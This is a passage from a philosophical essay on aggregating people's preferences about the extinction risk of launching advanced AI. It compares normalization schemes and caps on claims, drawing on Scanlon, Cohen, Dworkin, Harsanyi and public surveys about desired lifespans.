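| Equal variance | 5.7% |
| Equal distance from average to best | 5.3% |

So the objection that the scale is arbitrary is weaker here than it seems. A planner using any of these scales would reject a 10% risk and accept a 5% risk. The choice of outcomes affects the decision far more than the choice among these scales.

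### Which outcomes belong on the list

If Ben's utility keeps rising as life gets longer, he has no best outcome to set at 1. A planner can normalize his utilities only by choosing a list of outcomes and assigning 1 to the best outcome on that list.

Peitler and Schlag offer two principled lists of options, one limited to those available now and the other including everything that could be an option in the same setting. They recommend the longer list for public policy, because it keeps a government's decisions consistent over time, and the shorter one when the setting puts no natural limit on people's utilities. The launch is a public policy decision in which some people's utilities may have no limit, so the two recommendations conflict. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who could tailor the list to each case could justify almost any decision.

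Taken strictly, the shorter list has only two options, launching at the actual risk and holding off. Everyone then gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the sum becomes a majority vote with a cutoff of 4.8%. Variance normalization produces the same vote. Someone who slightly prefers launching therefore counts as much as someone who is terrified of it.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject such short lists partly because they cannot show that a decision matters more to some people than to others, and partly because they can lead a planner from one option to the next and back to the first. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first ranks launching AI now first, waiting ten years second and never launching third. The second ranks waiting first, never launching second and launching now third. The third would most like AI never to exist, but if it will be built,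 they want it while they are alive to benefit, so they prefer launching now to waiting. Two-thirds of people then prefer launching now to waiting, two-thirds prefer waiting to never launching, and two-thirds prefer never launching to launching now.

Adding outcomes to the list can change the decision even if they have nothing to do with the present choice. Suppose we add one that the enthusiasts consider 100 times better than successful AI, perhaps a life 100 times longer again, while the majority think it no better than success. For the enthusiasts, the new outcome is worth 1, success 0.01 and ordinary life 0.000001. Success then has an average utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9901, while holding off still has one of about 0.943. The cutoff falls from 5.7% to 4.8%, almost exactly what the majority would accept on their own. The enthusiasts want the launch as much as before, but their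 preference counts for 99% less in the average. Karni and Weymark concede that their rule can reverse a decision in this way and call it arguably unsatisfactory.

Defenders can answer that the planner learns something from the new outcome. If Ben could have a life 100 times better than success, then success is a modest prize by his own standards, just as an extra toy is for a child who might have died. The planner would also leave the cutoff at 5.7% if everyone thought the new outcome 100 times better than success, because all the scales would shrink together. This answer is fair when the new outcome could really happen, but much less convincing when Ben can only imagine it.

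Adding a terrible outcome can have the opposite effect. Suppose the list includes a future of lasting misery, which everyone considers 100 times as far below death as an ordinary life is above it. A majority member's range grows from 1.05 ordinary lives to 101.05, so everything at stake for them in the launch now takes up only about 1% of their scale. An enthusiast's range grows only from 10,000 to 10,100. The social cutoff rises from 5.7% to 51%, even if the misery has no chance of happening whether or not the launch goes ahead. Range normalization therefore protects the majority only if the list contains no sufficiently bad future.

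*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this weakness to a remark of Arrow's in 1951, and avoids it by leaving out dominated alternatives, meaning those for which some other alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. That would remove the future of lasting misery, but it would also remove death and ordinary life, since everyone in the example thinks success is better than either. Only success would be left, and a single outcome has no range. If we apply the same test to the two options of launching and holding off, both remain whenever people disagree, and the result is again a majority vote.

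In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong suggests another way to keep terrible but irrelevant outcomes from setting the scale. He would set each person's scale by the gap between their favourite option and what they could expect if a randomly chosen person decided. Nobody would choose lasting misery, so it doesn't affect the scale. But the method favours majorities, as Armstrong notes. In the 99-to-1 population, a majority member has a 99% chance that the random person agrees with them, so getting their own way would improve their prospects very little. Dividing by this small improvement gives each majority member 99 times the weight of an enthusiast.

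A commenter on that post raised another difficulty, which arises when people learn new facts. The commenter's example was the size of the universe, but the same thing could happen with lifespans. Suppose Ben values every year equally, and the planner has set Ben's scale assuming that success would give him 1,400 years. Researchers then find that it would give him 140,000. If the planner keeps the old scale, success is worth 100 to Ben on a scale that was supposed to stop at 1, and he may become a utility monster. If the planner sets a new scale, Ben's wish for the first 1,400 years counts for a hundredth of what it did before.

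One can also choose the list by asking what people would agree to. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, assigns each person 0 if they fail to agree and considers only options that leave nobody below 0. If society holds off unless everyone agrees to launch, the majority can veto launching at any risk above 4.8%. If the developers will launch unless everyone agrees to stop them, the enthusiasts can veto holding off at any risk below 99.99%. The scale therefore depends on which side needs the other's permission, which bargaining theory takes as given.

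### An odd number of stars

An old example from online discussions of utilitarianism shows how rescaling can create a utility monster where there was none. Cara and Dan have identical preferences, except that Cara also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, which matters to her 99 times as much as everything else put together. Nobody can change the number of stars, so they always make the same choices. Range normalization compresses Cara's other preferences into a hundredth of her scale, while the same preferences fill Dan's whole scale. If they both need the last hospital bed, his claim counts 100 times as much as hers, which makes him a utility monster even though he doesn't want the bed any more than she does.

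The stars can be left off the list because no decision can affect them. That reasoning is harder to apply to longer lives, because radical life extension is not available today and people disagree about whether it ever will be. If a planner includes it, enthusiasts are in Cara's position whenever the decision is about anything else. An ordinary lifespan is worth 0.952 to a majority member and 0.0001 to an enthusiast, so a hospital that added up these numbers would let about 9,500 enthusiasts die to save one majority member.

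Few people would call that an equal scale. A defender could make everyone's life count equally in hospitals by using a shorter list there, with an ordinary lifespan as the best outcome. But the planner would then be changing the list between decisions, which leads to circular choices, and would have to explain why Ben's hopes are relevant to AI policy but not to medicine.

Range normalization can also stretch weak preferences. A man might find his life only slightly better than death, and a much longer life only slightly better than that. His worst outcome still becomes 0 and his best becomes 1, the same as for someone who desperately wants to live. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post complained that the method gives "overwhelming weight to theories that happen to not care about anything bad happening", and the same could be true of people.

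One defence of the method is that the man would make the same choices between death, ordinary life and success if he cared a great deal about all three in the same proportions. To learn that he barely cares, the planner has to ask about something else, such as how much pain he would endure to stay alive. If severe pain goes on the list and he would endure very little of it, the launch takes up only a small part of his range and he loses most of his influence over it. Adding outcomes to the list can therefore identify people who barely care, but the more extreme those outcomes are, the more they determine everyone's weight.

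The same commenter proposed counting a dollar as worth the same to everyone instead, since most decisions involve small, familiar changes. Another possible unit is a small share of everything a person owns. Both units keep remote bliss and misery out of the calculation, but they bring back the problem that Brekke found in cost-benefit analysis, because people who care less about the chosen unit get more weight.

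### Equal respect and differences in intensity

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* offers as one reason for adding utilities on a common scale that it resembles giving each voter one vote. Another is that a planner may care about what fraction of their greatest possible happiness each person achieves, rather than the amount. Critics reply that a fraction of a large happiness is worth more than the same fraction of a small one, so a common scale ignores how much people gain.

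The criticism is partly mistaken, because the common scale does reflect how strongly people feel about one outcome compared with another. Ben gains 0.99 from a successful launch and loses 0.01 if everyone dies, while Ana gains 0.01 and loses 0.99. His hope therefore counts 99 times as much as hers, and her fear counts 99 times as much as his. The scale equalizes only the total distance between each person's worst and best outcomes.

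Peitler and Schlag's example of a company that sells to students and adults shows that adding up dollars and putting everyone on the same scale can favour different policies. The company would charge students $20 and adults $35 if it could set separate prices, but $30 if it had to charge everyone the same. A single price would make the adults $18,750 better off in total and the students $7,500 worse off, so the usual calculation in dollars favours it. Peitler and Schlag instead assign a utility of 1 to each group's best possible price, which is zero. On this scale, a single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33, so relative utilitarianism favours separate prices if the groups are equally large.

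The adults' larger gain in dollars might mean that they want the product more, or only that they have more money. Ignoring the difference is an improvement if it reflects only money, but if the adults would enjoy the product more, relative utilitarianism discards information that a utilitarian should want. The adults could at least pay the students to accept a single price, which would leave both groups better off, whereas Ben cannot compensate Ana if the launch kills her.

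A common scale leaves out any differences in how good or bad outcomes can be for different people. Whether this matters depends on why a planner uses the scale, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three views. A planner might believe that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them, and their worst equally bad. This is hard to accept, because people seem to differ in how much joy and suffering they can feel. A planner might instead think that there is no fact about whose best outcome is better, so the common scale ignores nothing and is only a way to find terms that everyone could regard as fair. Or a planner might accept that some people's preferences are much stronger and still think it unfair for those people to dominate. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the utility monster as an example of someone whose preferences one might scale down for this reason.

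The second view fits Ben's case fairly well, because his gambles alone do not show that success would do him 100 times as much good as an ordinary life, or more good than it would do Ana. Peitler makes a similar distinction in bargaining. He normalizes the numbers when their size has no meaning of its own, and adds them unchanged when it does, for instance when they record what people would pay.

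Chappell's creature in constant agony is different, because we know about its suffering without inferring it from gambles. If the worst outcome on the creature's list is a year of torture and the worst on a human's is a week of mild suffering, range normalization gives equal weight to preventing each. Adding torture to the human's list would correct most of this error. But if the creature could suffer more intensely than any human, range normalization would still give the extra suffering no weight.

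If a planner became convinced that Ben would benefit just as enormously, the planner would have to admit that the common scale ignores something real. Keeping Ben on that scale would then mean giving less weight to his sincere wish for a real benefit, and the planner would need a moral reason to do that.

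## The case for capping the claim, and the charge of arbitrariness

A planner who caps a claim counts a person's gain only up to a fixed limit. Range normalization rescales everyone's gains, whereas a cap changes nothing for people whose gains stay below the limit. A cap also differs from bounded utility, which would mean that a longer life has limited value for Ben. With a cap, the planner can accept everything Ben believes about the value of a longer life and limit only how much that value counts when other people share the risk.

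### What the level of the cap decides

In the population where 99% of people have a gain ratio V of 1.05 and 1% have a V of 10,000, an unnormalized sum gives a social cutoff of 99%. A cap replaces the 10,000 with a smaller number, and the cutoff then depends almost entirely on which number the planner picks.

| Cap on V | Highest personal cutoff the planner recognizes | Social cutoff if enthusiasts are 1% | Social cutoff if enthusiasts are 10% |
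|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.6% | 13% |
| 10 | 90% | 12% | 49% |
| 35 | 97% | 28% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 91% |
| None | 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

With a cap of 2, society accepts little more than the 4.8% risk that the majority would accept. With a cap of 100, one person in a hundred can still push the cutoff past 50%. A planner who had already settled on a 10% cutoff could get it by setting the cap at about 7, or a 50% cutoff by setting it at 96. Unless there is an independent reason for the number, choosing the cap amounts to choosing the cutoff.

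The last column shows that a cap limits each person's influence but not a group's. That may be right, since a tenth of the population has a better claim to sway a decision than a hundredth does. But the other nine-tenths would still refuse any risk above 4.8%.

A cap can also override a wish that everyone shares. If every person had a V of 35, they would all accept a risk of up to 97%, yet a cap of 2 would give a social cutoff of 50%. The planner would then forbid a launch with a 60% risk even though everyone wanted it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised a general form of this objection. They argued that any standard of social welfare that depends on more than people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers them by giving unanimous preferences priority and applying rules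 of fairness only when people disagree.

For the launch, this would mean ignoring the cap as long as everyone agreed. A single objector among eight billion people would be enough to bring the cap back and lower the cutoff from 97% to 50%. Chang accepts that his proposals break some conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but he considers those conditions too strict.

Alternatively, the planner could scale down all of an enthusiast's utilities by the same factor until success is worth 2. The sum would then never go against a preference that everyone shares, and the social cutoff in the 99-to-1 population would be 6.6%. But an enthusiast's ordinary life would count for only 0.0002 times as much as anyone else's. Range normalization has the same problem with hospital beds.

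### Strong wishes and strong claims

The anthology *Preferences* opens with opposing quotations. The political philosopher John Rawls writes: "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." The psychologist and philosopher William James suggests that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake alone. A cap on Ben's claim is easier to defend if Rawls is right.

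In *Preference and urgency*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) gave an example that supports Rawls. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argued that the man has a stronger claim on strangers for help getting enough to eat than for help with the monument, even if both would demand the same of them. The man may still have some claim to help with the monument, but the strength of that claim depends on what kind of interest it serves, judged by a standard other than his own priorities.

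Ben's V of 100 represents how he ranks a longer life against the one he has. On Scanlon's view, this ranking does not determine what Ana owes him. We would have to ask what he stands to gain, what she stands to lose, and how urgent each is.

Harsanyi, whose theorem leaves each person's weight open, thought willingness to take risks should count for a good deal. He argues in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that society should give priority to intense desires, and that taking large risks to satisfy a desire is one sign of its intensity. He describes a person who risks death to escape a despotic government that has barred them from university. That person evidently values an education enormously, and Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving high priority to helping them get one.

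This is probably the best case for counting Ben's gambles as evidence of a strong claim. But the would-be student risked only their own life. We can admire that and want to help without concluding that the student would have been justified in gambling with the lives of everyone else in the country.

Harsanyi also expects a large utility to have an explanation. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he must value the prize at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. The explanation might be that he needs the $1,000 as a deposit on a car, which he can't buy in pieces. It is hard to find such an ordinary explanation for a V of 10,000, because Ben could enjoy a longer life one year at a time.

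Scanlon proposes judging claims by an objective standard instead, but he admits that the reasons for doing so seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". If we say that food is more urgent than a monument because food matters more, we have only repeated the judgment we wanted to explain.

One of Scanlon's suggestions is that an interest is peripheral if a person might never have developed it. Nearly everybody needs food, but a person can easily go through life without wanting to build a monument. Religion is an awkward case because many people have none, yet we treat freedom of worship as urgent. Scanlon answers that religion, or something like it, is central to anyone's life.

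In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) asks how the thing that every normal life is supposed to contain must resemble religion. If it need only matter a great deal to the person, Scanlon is back to measuring claims by strength of preference. If it must resemble religion in some other way, Cohen cannot see what in every normal life does. He concludes that some urgent interests are not universal, and warns that whether an interest counts as universal depends on how generally we describe it.

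That warning applies to Ben. If we describe his interest as living for 1,400 years, it looks more like the monument, and a cap of 2 might seem generous. But we could also describe it as staying alive. Almost everyone shares that interest, and few are more urgent, so it is hard to justify any cap below 35, the number of times longer his life would be in Bostrom's calculation. Switching descriptions changes the social cutoff from 5.6% to 28%.

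### Expensive tastes

A related dispute concerns people who need more than others to be equally satisfied. In *What is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a wealthy man with several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If equality means equal welfare, both should inherit extra money, the blind child to make up for the disability and the playboy to pay for his tastes. Dworkin thinks equality concerns resources instead, and that people's shares should make up for disabilities but not for expensive tastes.

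Cohen agrees that the playboy has no claim, but thinks this is because he could have avoided his tastes. Dworkin's example is Louis, who has trained himself to need vintage claret and plovers' eggs. Cohen compares him with Paul, who loves photography, hates fishing and can't help either preference. Photography costs much more than fishing, so Paul's life goes worse than that of Fred, who happens to love fishing. Cohen would subsidize Paul's hobby but not Louis's tastes, while Dworkin would subsidize neither.

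Whether Ben has an expensive taste depends on how we compare him with Ana. If a successful launch is equally good for both of them, Ben gets almost nothing from an ordinary life, and he resembles Louis, who is miserable without his claret. If an ordinary life is equally good for both, Ben gets a hundred times as much from success, and he resembles Nozick's monster. His choices fit either description. A rule for making people equally satisfied would favour Ben on the first comparison, because he is so badly off, and a rule for maximizing the total would favour him on the second, because he gains so much.

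On Dworkin's view, Ben has no special claim in either case. He and Ana can each expect another forty years, and being less satisfied with that does not entitle him to more.

How Ben came to want a longer life matters to Cohen. Someone who has dreaded death since childhood resembles Paul, whereas someone who set out to become dissatisfied with an ordinary lifespan resembles Louis. Most people would fall in between, and Cohen says that choice is a matter of degree. He also considers Scanlon's example of a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. The believer did not choose the guilt, but he thinks he ought to feel it and would not give it up. Cohen therefore revises his rule so that people have a claim only when they suffer from something they neither chose nor would choose to keep. Ben easily passes this test, since he did not choose to be mortal and would rather not be.

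Knight (2009) notes that Cohen later modified his position again, becoming more sympathetic to tastes that rest on a judgment about what is valuable. This too seems to help Ben, who regards death as a real evil and would not call his wish to avoid it a mere craving.

Cohen wants people to be only as equal as other values allow, and he compares aid for Paul to the way towns subsidize leisure facilities. By that reasoning, Ben might have a claim to public spending on ageing research, but a claim on Ana's life would require a much stronger principle. None of these arguments tells us where to set the cap either, because they are about which tastes society should pay for, not how heavily to weigh the ones that qualify.

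### Leaving some preferences out

If a planner may refuse to count certain preferences at all, counting others only in part seems less drastic. Chang takes an example from Amartya Sen in which a poor person gains at a rich person's expense. In one version the government redistributes some of the rich person's wealth, and in the other it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both versions, a planner who looks only at utilities must regard the versions as equally good, which almost nobody believes.

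Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum. He draws his reason from utilitarianism itself, which he bases on sympathy for other people. Sympathy for one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi would also count what he calls true preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He rejects any broader power to overrule people, because he thinks what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own preferences.

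In *Laundering preferences* (2010), the political theorist Robert Goodin looks for further grounds of this kind. He suggests that we can sometimes disregard one of a person's preferences by appealing to another, such as a smoker's wish that he did not want to smoke. People may also agree to give up meddlesome preferences about each other's lives, provided everybody else does the same.

Most of these grounds don't fit Ben. He bears no one malice, and he doesn't wish he cared less about dying. The requirement to count informed preferences could apply to him if his cutoff rested on a mistake about what the medicine could do, but it could apply to Ana too. Cohen describes Sen's argument that people adjust their expectations to their circumstances, so someone who has learned to stay cheerful in adversity still has a claim to help. Ana's calm about dying at eighty might be such an adjustment. If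 it is, a planner who corrected both their preferences might raise her V as well as lower his.

Screening can also exclude prejudiced desires that are widespread but only moderately strong, which a cap on intensity would not affect. Bernard Williams asked whether utilitarians should count the distress of a prejudiced majority who cannot bear knowing that a small minority exists. The British philosopher R. M. Hare replied to this sort of example by conceding that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh their suffering, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had so intense a desire. Chang answers that the desires need not be especially intense, because enough people with moderate ones would produce the same total. The launch presents the opposite difficulty, because the preference is innocent but extremely strong.

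Goodin distinguishes two kinds of rules: those that exclude some preferences before the planner adds them up, and those that forbid certain outcomes whatever the total. Rights usually belong to the second kind. A right against deadly risks imposed by others would protect Ana without discounting anything Ben wants. But a right against every such risk would forbid driving, so the planner would again have to choose a number, in this case for how much risk is too much.

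Goodin prefers to exclude preferences because even counting a degrading one disrespects the people it degrades. Ben's wish to live degrades nobody, so refusing to count it would more likely be disrespectful than counting it.

A cap might also come from the idea of a reasonable attitude to risk. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains the philosopher Lara Buchak's distinction between rational attitudes, which only have to be coherent, and reasonable ones, which must meet further standards. For example, preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger might be coherent, but it would not be reasonable. Buchak suggests that a person can reasonably care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more.

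Buchak's figure is a limit on caution, and a planner would need a matching limit on boldness to restrain Ben. She offers the figure as a rough indication of where the boundary lies, so a cap based on it would rest on judgment, though at least judgment about risk in general and not about the launch in particular.

### The charge at full strength

Ben is sincere, and his wish harms nobody in itself. Nearly everyone shares it to some degree, since most people would take steps to avoid dying this year and will probably feel the same next year. So the usual reasons for ignoring a preference don't apply. If a planner still chooses a cap of 2, and its main effect is to rule out a launch the planner already disliked, Ben can fairly say that the planner chose the number to fit a decision already made.

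Scanlon's test may even support Ben's claim, because survival is a standard example of an urgent need. Suppose the developers hold off and Ben is dying in hospital forty years from now. His need for treatment will be as urgent as anyone's, and if the treatment works, his need will be just as urgent the next time he falls ill. So his demand for 1,400 years, which looks extravagant, could be a long series of ordinary demands not to die yet.

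A low cap would also affect people who have no special enthusiasm for long life. A woman with one year to live might expect 40 if advanced AI led to a cure. Her V is 40, and she could sensibly accept a risk of up to 97.5% to her own life. With a cap of 2, a planner would count only one of her 39 extra years. The cap treats her like a healthy enthusiast who wants to live for centuries, because it is set as a multiple of the years each person already expects.

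The planner could fix this by capping extra years instead of multiples. If nobody's gain could count for more than 80 years, the woman's 39 would count in full. Ben's gain of 1,360 years would count as 80, giving him 120 years instead of 40, or a V of 3. If the 1% of enthusiasts all had a V of 3, the social cutoff would be 6.5%. This cap is more humane, but the planner would still have to defend the number 80. It is about a normal lifespan, which seems a natural choice mainly because people do not yet live longer.

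The argument from a series of urgent needs is weaker than it first appears. An urgent need gives a patient a claim to treatment, but doctors may not endanger another patient to provide it. Ana's need to survive this year is also urgent, and the launch threatens it now, whereas Ben's need for hospital treatment is decades away. Urgency therefore gives Ana a strong reason to object to the launch. Ben's claim should not count 10,000 times as much as hers, because on an objective standard she has the same interest in living to 1,400 as Ben, however little she thinks about it. But if those years are equally urgent for everyone, the social cutoff returns to Bostrom's 97%.

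### Applying the same rule to the other side

If a planner would cap Ben's claim but not the claim of someone with an equally extreme stake in stopping AI, the planner is probably objecting to what Ben wants rather than to the size of his claim. A simple test is whether the planner would cap both minorities in the earlier population, where 1% value humanity's survival at 10,000 ordinary lives and another 1% value longer life as highly.

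Capping only the gains from AI would deserve the charge of arbitrariness, because it would leave the first group's stake untouched. Average utility would be 100.99 if the developers held off and about 101.05 if they succeeded, and the social cutoff would be 0.06%. The planner would have replaced one dominant minority with another. Applying the cap of 2 to whatever anyone valued above death would be much easier to defend. The averages would then be 1.01 and 1.069, and the cutoff would be 5.5%.

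A sharper test is a religious woman who is certain that building a superhuman mind would deprive everybody of eternal life. Her stake in preventing the launch is infinite, so if the planner counted it in full, she alone would reduce the social cutoff to zero. If another believer were equally certain that the launch would bring about paradise, the sum of the stakes would be undefined. A two-sided cap of 2 treats an infinite stake the same as a stake of 10,000, so the planner can still decide. Most people who think Ben deserves his full weight would hesitate to give these believers theirs, though all three may be sincere.

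Some grounds for a cap pass the test better than others, and urgency mostly passes. Someone who would die to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 10,000 resembles Scanlon's monument builder, because their willingness to die does not determine what others owe. But extinction would also kill eight billion people, whose survival is urgent by any standard. The cap would therefore apply only to the additional value placed on future generations, just as it would apply only to the additional centuries in Ben's case.

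The argument from expensive tastes also applies to both sides. Ben's wish exposes Ana to the risk of death, and her caution could deprive him of 1,360 years of life. Cohen's emphasis on choice favours neither side, because some people have worked to deepen their concern for future generations as deliberately as others have worked to strengthen their wish for a longer life.

Some ways of screening preferences fail badly. Goodin explains that Dworkin worried about decisions based on external preferences, which concern other people's lives rather than one's own. Excluding all of them would remove concern for humanity's future but not Ben's wish to survive. Excluding only malicious preferences would affect neither.

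### A general rule or a rule for one group

Ben has less to complain about if the planner sets the cap in advance for everyone and for all similar decisions. He loses some influence but gains protection, because another minority might one day place infinite value on stopping research into ageing, or on a project that would require his death, and the same cap would limit their influence over him. This fits well with Goodin's idea of mutual restraint, in which each person gives up the power to outweigh everyone else on condition that everyone else does too.

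A rule that counts gains from life extension at most double is different, even if the number is the same. It singles out people whose views the planner already knows, and it doesn't protect them from anyone. Harsanyi discusses a similar danger in the work of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we are obliged to respect only legitimate interests but, as Harsanyi points out, gave no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Without one, a planner could call the interests of any inconvenient group illegitimate.

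A cap can be worded generally and still be unfair. A planner could survey the population, find that only the enthusiasts have a V above 2, and then announce a cap of 2 for everyone. One test is whether the planner would keep the cap in decisions with different winners. A planner who dropped it for the woman with one year to live but kept it for Ben would have to point to a relevant difference between them, such as her being much worse off. That may well be a good reason, but then the rule should include it.

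Harsanyi's own version of utilitarianism suggests a way to choose the level of the cap. He would pick the moral rule that would produce the highest total utility if everyone knew about it and could adjust to it. Applied to caps, this method would weigh how much people value protection from extreme minorities against how much a cap would hurt people with extreme wishes. But to find the best cap, the planner would have to add Ben's losses to Ana's gains, which requires a common scale. If Ben's losses count without limit, the best choice may be no cap. Scanlon's worry about circularity therefore applies to this method too.

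A vote could set the level of the cap without solving the philosophical problem. People would have the best reason to accept the result if they voted before knowing which side the cap would favour. That would be difficult with AI, because the developers, the enthusiasts and their opponents have already stated their positions.

### What exaggeration can gain

All of this assumes that the planner knows what people want. In practice, the planner would have to rely largely on what they say, and people can gain by exaggerating when utilities are summed without being normalized. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* observes that if goods were divided this way, a person who reported the highest utility for every item would receive all of them.

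Helping the worst-off person first would still tempt people to misreport their utilities, because it would reward them for reporting unusually low ones. Ben might describe his present life as barely worth living.

A cap limits what exaggeration can achieve, but only a low cap limits it much. Suppose everyone who wants a launch claims the maximum V, and everyone who opposes it claims a V of 1, meaning success would be no improvement. With a cap of 100, the 1% willing to take a large risk could still secure a launch at any risk up to about 50%. A cap of 35 would lower that limit to 25%. With a cap of 2, they could not secure a launch that the majority opposed, so the social cutoff would be the majority's own 4.8%.

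A common range works similarly. Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, so a supporter can at most claim that ordinary life is as bad as death, and an opponent that it is as good as success. If everyone exaggerated this much, the sum would favour a launch whenever the probability of disaster was lower than the share of people who wanted it. One percent of the population could not force through a 10% risk, however strongly they described their wishes.

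These incentives give a planner a reason to set a low cap, even without deciding how much Ben's wish matters. Harsanyi's student proved the strength of a desire by escaping, but Ben has no comparable way to prove his.

If Ben is telling the truth, he loses influence because other people might lie. That is unfair to him in one sense, but the planner can explain it without calling his values irrational or less important than Ana's. If someone found a reliable way to test sincerity, this explanation would no longer hold, and Ben could reasonably ask for a higher cap.

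## What people say about very long lives and AI risk

How much a planner needs a ceiling, a common scale or a cap depends partly on how many real people are like Ben. Many people would like to live much longer than anyone does now, and most Americans say they would under some wordings of the question. But cautious people can also want longer lives, and there is hardly any evidence on how much risk the public would accept to get them.

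### Naming an age

In September 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) reports a median answer of 90. A quarter of respondents named an age of 80 or less, 6% named one between 101 and 120, and 5% named a higher age. BenefitsPRO (2013) reported that Pew also found a median ideal lifespan of 90 in 2013. The average answer in 2025 was 91, which is 13 years above American life expectancy at birth, according to *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025). Men wanted to live to 93 on average and women to 88, although women live longer.

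Respondents could not enter a number above 200, and anyone who wanted to live longer was told to enter 200. The results therefore don't distinguish people who want to live 200 years from people who never want to die. But the limit also kept extreme answers from distorting the average. If every answer had equal weight, a single answer of one million would have raised the average by 114 years, much as one person with an enormous V can raise an unnormalized sum.

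The question also left out health, so people probably pictured old age as it is now. This may explain why some groups want shorter lives than they can expect. *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, a Japanese study of desired lifespan and mortality, cites a 2018 internet survey in which 1,500 people wanted to live to 77 on average, when life expectancy was 81 for men and 87 for women. Those who wanted shorter lives tended to be anxious about illness, money and isolation in old age. Young people are not much keener on long lives. *To Live or Die*, a paper about the wishes of people aged 100 and over, cites a study of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, of whom only 26% wanted to reach 100.

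Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) found that 38% of American adults would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 56% would not. Yet 68% thought most people would want them. Perhaps respondents were reluctant to admit wanting the treatments, or expected other people to stay healthier than they would. Half thought the treatments would be bad for society, and two-thirds expected only the wealthy to get them. More than half had never heard of the idea before the interview, so many of these answers were first reactions.

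### Guaranteeing good health

People's answers change a great deal when they are promised health. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they wished to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. Each person answered for staying young in mind and body, in mind only, and in body only. When only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65% chose 85, but when both did, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

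Part of this shift probably comes from what guaranteed health was compared with. Reaching 120 with a young mind in a failing body, or the reverse, is bleak, and may be worse than what people imagine when nobody mentions health. The same people also answered for all three situations, which made the contrast obvious. When Donner and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,500 people on Google's survey service, 74% wanted to live to 120 or more with guaranteed health and 57% without it, a shift of 17 percentage points compared with about 45 in the first survey. One of the researchers worked for a foundation devoted to extending health, and their paper argues for more spending on ageing research, but they published the full data.

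The most enthusiastic answers about endless life come from a series of small American polls. In *My hobby* (2026), the blogger nablatheta describes paying a commercial service to ask people whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" and be free to change their mind at any time. Of those asked, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure. Adding to the question that society had solved overpopulation and inequality made almost no difference. Each poll sampled 200 to 500 people, who answered in return for gift cards, and the blogger weighted the results to match the census. The service's terms forbid naming it, which makes the figures harder to check.

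Saying yes to this question requires no sacrifice, so anyone who thinks an endless healthy life would be even slightly better than an ordinary one should accept, particularly if they can opt out whenever they like. In the earlier 99-to-1 population, everyone would say yes, including the 99% who would refuse any extinction risk above 4.8%.

Support fell when the same benefit came with drawbacks. Another of nablatheta's polls asked about cryonics, the preservation of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. Only 27% wanted this for themselves and 46% did not, even assuming doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever. Asked whether greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no.

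### Wanting the life but not the AI

In the same series, 6% of respondents said building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75% said it would be a bad one. If both polls describe the American public accurately, at least 41% of Americans would choose to live forever and also oppose building superintelligence, because the 66% who would live forever and the 75% who oppose building it add up to 141%. At most one in eleven of those who would live forever (6% out of 66%) could favour building it.

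The poll asked about AI without mentioning a longer life in return, and many respondents may never have connected the two, so their answers don't show that they considered Ben's gamble and rejected it. In mid-2025, only 25% of people in the series thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, though this rose to 35% about half a year later. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When nablatheta asked about AI that could improve itself, 12% called it a good idea, twice as many as for superintelligence, and 69% called it a bad one.

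### What hospital patients would give up

Questions about trade-offs show more about how strongly people want something, because they have to give something up to get it. Bostrom cites one study that used such a question as evidence against the "full cup" view. For *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres. They asked each patient how much time in excellent health would be as good as one year in their present state. The average answer was 9.7 months. While 69% would give up at most a month, only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good.

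The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* adds that 41% would give up no time. Tsevat told the newspaper that people probably adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable. If so, the answers reflect both how good the patients found their current lives and how much they wanted to go on living. The researchers also excluded hospice patients, who might have answered differently.

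But 6% of the patients would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their present condition. Patients with more symptoms of depression tended to give up more time for better health, although the link was modest.

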